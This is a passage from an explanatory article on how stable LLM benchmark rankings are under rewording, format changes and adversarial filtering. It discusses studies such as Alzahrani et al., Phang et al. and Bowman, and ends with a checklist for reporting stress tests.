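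With 34 models, a τ of 0.9 allows 28 swapped pairs, exactly enough to reverse the order of the top eight models while the rest stay in place. Nothing suggests that this happened to Lunardi and colleagues' models, but their τ values don't rule it out. The top four models on MMLU all scored 80% or 81% on the original questions, so their order was uncertain even before the rewording. The same caution applies to Kostić and colleagues' rank correlations, which were 0.98 on MMLU and 0.87 to 0.93 on their other benchmarks.

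Someone choosing between the top models should compare them directly. McNemar's test does this using *b*, the number of items that only the first model gets right, and *c*, the number that only the second gets right. A tester can also count how often each model comes first across random mixtures of wordings like those of Lunardi and colleagues. If the leader wins 950 of 1,000 mixtures, wording is unlikely to determine which model ranks first, but if it wins only 500, the published order depends partly on how the items were phrased.

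Detecting a difference between two models takes a lot of data when both score near the ceiling. A rise from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors as a rise from 80% to 81%, but Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, estimate that detecting the smaller rise takes about a hundred times as many items. A paired comparison may need fewer items. If the two models disagree a tenth as often at the higher accuracy, about ten times as many items should be enough.

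### When the format moves models

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, found much less stable rankings. They ran 11 models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Phi families on MMLU. In the standard version, the model is given the question and four lettered options, and its answer is the letter to which it assigns the highest probability. The researchers kept the questions the same and changed the options, the letters, the scoring or the surrounding prompt. The figures below are derived from their published scores on all of MMLU.

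| Change | τ with the original ranking | Largest move |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the subject's name from the prompt | 0.96 | 1 place |
| Shuffling the options together with their letters | 0.89 | 2 places (Phi-2, 6th to 8th) |
| Replacing A, B, C and D with rare symbols | 0.64 | 4 places (Yi 6B, 3rd to 7th; Phi-2, 6th to 10th) |
| Scoring each option without showing the others | 0.53 | 5 places (Yi 6B, 3rd to 8th) |
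| Making B the correct answer every time | 0.53 | 8 places (Llama 2 7B Chat, 10th to 2nd) |
| Making A the correct answer every time | 0.45 | 10 places (Llama 2 7B, last to first) |

Llama 2 7B came first in the last row because it tends to answer A, not because it had become the best model. It scored 66% when the correct answer was always A and 23% when it was always D, against 42% on the standard test. In the equation for the gap, *s* is large and differs between models because they tend to choose different letters. No real test has the same answer throughout, so the moves of eight and ten places show a bias but don't estimate how much an ordinary ranking would change.

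Shuffling the options is more realistic, and the evidence on it is mixed. In the version in the table, each option kept its letter, so a model's preference for answering A would have helped or hurt as much as before. Alzahrani and colleagues also moved the options to different letters in three subjects, after checking by hand that no option referred to another, as "both A and B" does. In that test, τ was only 0.56, and Yi 6B fell from third to ninth. But the three subjects have about 300 questions in all, so each score has a standard error of nearly three points, and seven of the 11 models started between 35% and 42%, close enough to trade places easily.

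The two studies are compatible, because they differ in four ways that affect the ranking:

- **What changed.** Lunardi and colleagues reworded the question and kept the options in place. Alzahrani and colleagues mainly changed how the options looked or how the program scored them.
- **How far apart the models were.** Lunardi and colleagues' models averaged between 24% and 87%. On the standard version of MMLU, seven of Alzahrani and colleagues' 11 models were within about nine points of each other.
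- **How much averaging there was.** Lunardi and colleagues compared the original ranking with one based on the median of many mixtures of wordings. Alzahrani and colleagues compared it with one altered version at a time.
- **How many models there were.** A swap between two neighbours lowers τ by 0.036 with 11 models and by 0.004 with 34.

The evidence suggests that rewording questions rarely changes the ranking of models that differ widely in performance, while changing the answer format can reorder models that perform similarly. Yi 6B's drops in rank might mean that it had overfitted to MMLU's format, as Alzahrani and colleagues suggest, but they couldn't check because its training data isn't public.

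They recommend showing the model all the options and then scoring the text of each one instead of its letter. This reduced the letter bias, though they admit it doesn't make rankings fully robust. Having a model judge written answers, as Hua and colleagues did, seems better where the budget allows.

### Rewrites that favour some models

Rewrites can be unfair to particular models. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, looked for small edits to MMLU questions that would lower one model's score but not the others', and found that such edits can change the order of models. They used only 285 questions and mainly tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and some results come from a single MMLU subject.

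Researchers can bias a ranking toward their own model without intending to cheat. If they check only their own model's failures and throw out the faulty rewrites they find, they remove that model's unfair losses but leave many of its rivals' in place. It is safer to settle on the rewrites before running any model, and to look for faulty ones in a random sample or among every model's failures.

A test made from one model's mistakes is unfair in a more predictable way. Suppose that models P and Q each get 900 of 1,000 items right, and that 40 of their 100 mistakes are on the same items. On a stress set made of P's mistakes, P scores 0% and Q scores 60%. The scores are reversed on a set made of Q's mistakes. Both models are equally accurate on the original items, so their ranking on the stress set depends only on whose mistakes the builders used. A model similar to P that shares 80 of its mistakes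 would score 20% on P's set.

Bowman and Dahl object to such tests partly because they encourage researchers to build models that are different without being better. A team could climb the ranking by training its model on data the original model never saw, so that it makes different mistakes.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effect with 18 models from families such as BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa. They used each model in turn as the adversary, the model that decides which test items are hard. Their filter works like this:

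1. Train the adversary on part of the training data, and record its internal representation of every item.
2. Train many simple classifiers on random samples of these representations.
3. Remove the test items that most of the classifiers get right.
4. Repeat until there are few easy items left to remove.

They applied it to SNLI, MNLI and two sets of commonsense questions. Stronger adversaries left harder items. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none got above 45% on the items left after filtering with the strongest DeBERTa model. The models' ranking also varied with the adversary, especially on SNLI and MNLI.

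Some of that disorder must be noise, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge. When all 18 models score between 35% and 45% and guessing gives 33%, a handful of answers can move a model several places. But when the adversary and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, all but the weakest models fell several places, and none rose in any of the four datasets. Noise doesn't explain this pattern, because in a random reshuffle many of the models from the lower half would have moved up.

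The original labellers also agreed less on the filtered items, and the stronger the adversary, the less they agreed. So a ranking on such a set depends heavily on the items with the most doubtful answers. Phang and colleagues think these items could still be useful if models had to predict the distribution of people's answers instead of the majority answer.

The evidence is thinner for items written by people trying to fool a model. Phang and colleagues trained a range of models on SNLI and MNLI and tested them on the second and third rounds of Nie and colleagues' ANLI, where the adversary, the model people tried to fool, was RoBERTa. Most models scored about at chance, the largest DeBERTa models scored higher, and RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below chance. Only two of the tested models had been adversaries in ANLI or in a similar reading comprehension set, so Phang and colleagues draw no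 firm conclusion. They recommend testing a wide range of models and advise against using the adversary's score to show how hard a test is. Leaving the adversary and closely related models out of the ranking also makes sense.

### Human level and hard items

A claim that models have reached human level can be wrong even on the original test items, because some of them are ambiguous. Bowman and Dahl give the example of whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would probably say no, but some people, including regulators, have argued that it does. A model can learn from the training set how annotators usually answer such items, while a person taking the test gives their own opinion, so the model has an advantage in matching the majority. Bowman and Dahl cite an estimate that 20% of the items in several entailment datasets are significantly ambiguous.

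Stress sets can produce the opposite mistake. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, points out that even a careful person disagrees with the majority on some items. That person would score 0% on a test made up of only those items, just as model P did on its own mistakes. Bowman therefore regards absolute scores on such tests as meaningless measures of ability. A model's low score contradicts a claim of human-level performance only if people do well on the same items, which is why the human scores on HANS and the Amazon reviews matter.

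### Old failures and new models

Bowman's main complaint is that researchers often cite an old model's failure on a stress test as if it were a limit of current models. Jia and Liang's distracting sentences are the leading example. The systems they tested in 2017 had learned from SQuAD without BERT-style pretraining, but researchers were still citing the results years later as evidence about current systems, even though scores on the same tests had since improved a great deal. These are the F1 scores Bowman collected.

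| System | Year | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

Within two years, the gap to a perfect AddSent score had halved, from 61 points to 31, but the distracting sentences still lowered XLNet-Base's score by 20 points.

Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers analysing pretrained models from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT. Such delays can be reasonable, because careful analysis takes time and using older models makes it easier to reproduce earlier findings. But a reader who sets these papers against the latest benchmark results will be comparing the weaknesses of old models with the strengths of new ones. The gap between old and new models can be large. BERT did slightly worse than chance on SuperGLUE's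 Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%.

In Bowman's view, this habit is partly an overreaction to hype, and it can backfire. A company that sees a system working well has little reason to trust researchers who insist that it understands nothing, even when they later give accurate warnings about harm. Bowman also worries that people who underestimate current systems will prepare badly for more capable ones.

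Some readers accepted the examples but doubted that hype was the cause. Researchers in many fields benefit when existing methods look worse than their own, and they often copy citations without checking what the original study tested. This seems more likely than hype to explain papers that describe an old weakness and then propose a fix. On this view, some researchers waste work on problems that newer models no longer have.

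An old failure is a reason to run the test again, without assuming that the result has changed. On HANS, for example, Llama 3.1 8B still failed most of the items where word overlap is misleading, while GPT-4o did far better. A general claim about whether language models fail on these items would therefore be wrong about one of the two models.

### What a report of a stress test should state

Bowman proposes that anyone describing a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model. Jo and Wilson's "Evaluation Card" asks evaluators to say what a higher score is supposed to mean and which sources of variation they held fixed. Together with the checks for bad rewrites and noise, these suggest a short checklist:

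1. **The claim.** Say whether the test concerns a score, an order of models or a claim of human level, and what ability the score is meant to reflect.
2. **The models.** Give exact names, versions and reasoning settings, and say how the models compare with the best ones available at the time.
3. **The rewrites.** Describe the rule and who or what applied it. Say whether any model's answers influenced the choice of items, and which model's. Count the items that were discarded or left unchanged.
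4. **The stated answers.** Report the share of bad rewrites in a random sample, and human scores on the original and new items.
5. **The drop.** Give both scores, the number of flips in each direction, a confidence interval and the flip rate on an identical rerun.
6. **The order.** Give τ together with the range of scores, and compare the top models directly.
7. **The setup.** State the prompt, the order of the options and the scoring method, and say whether the result holds when they change.
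8. **The cause.** List the explanations that the evidence rules out and those that remain.
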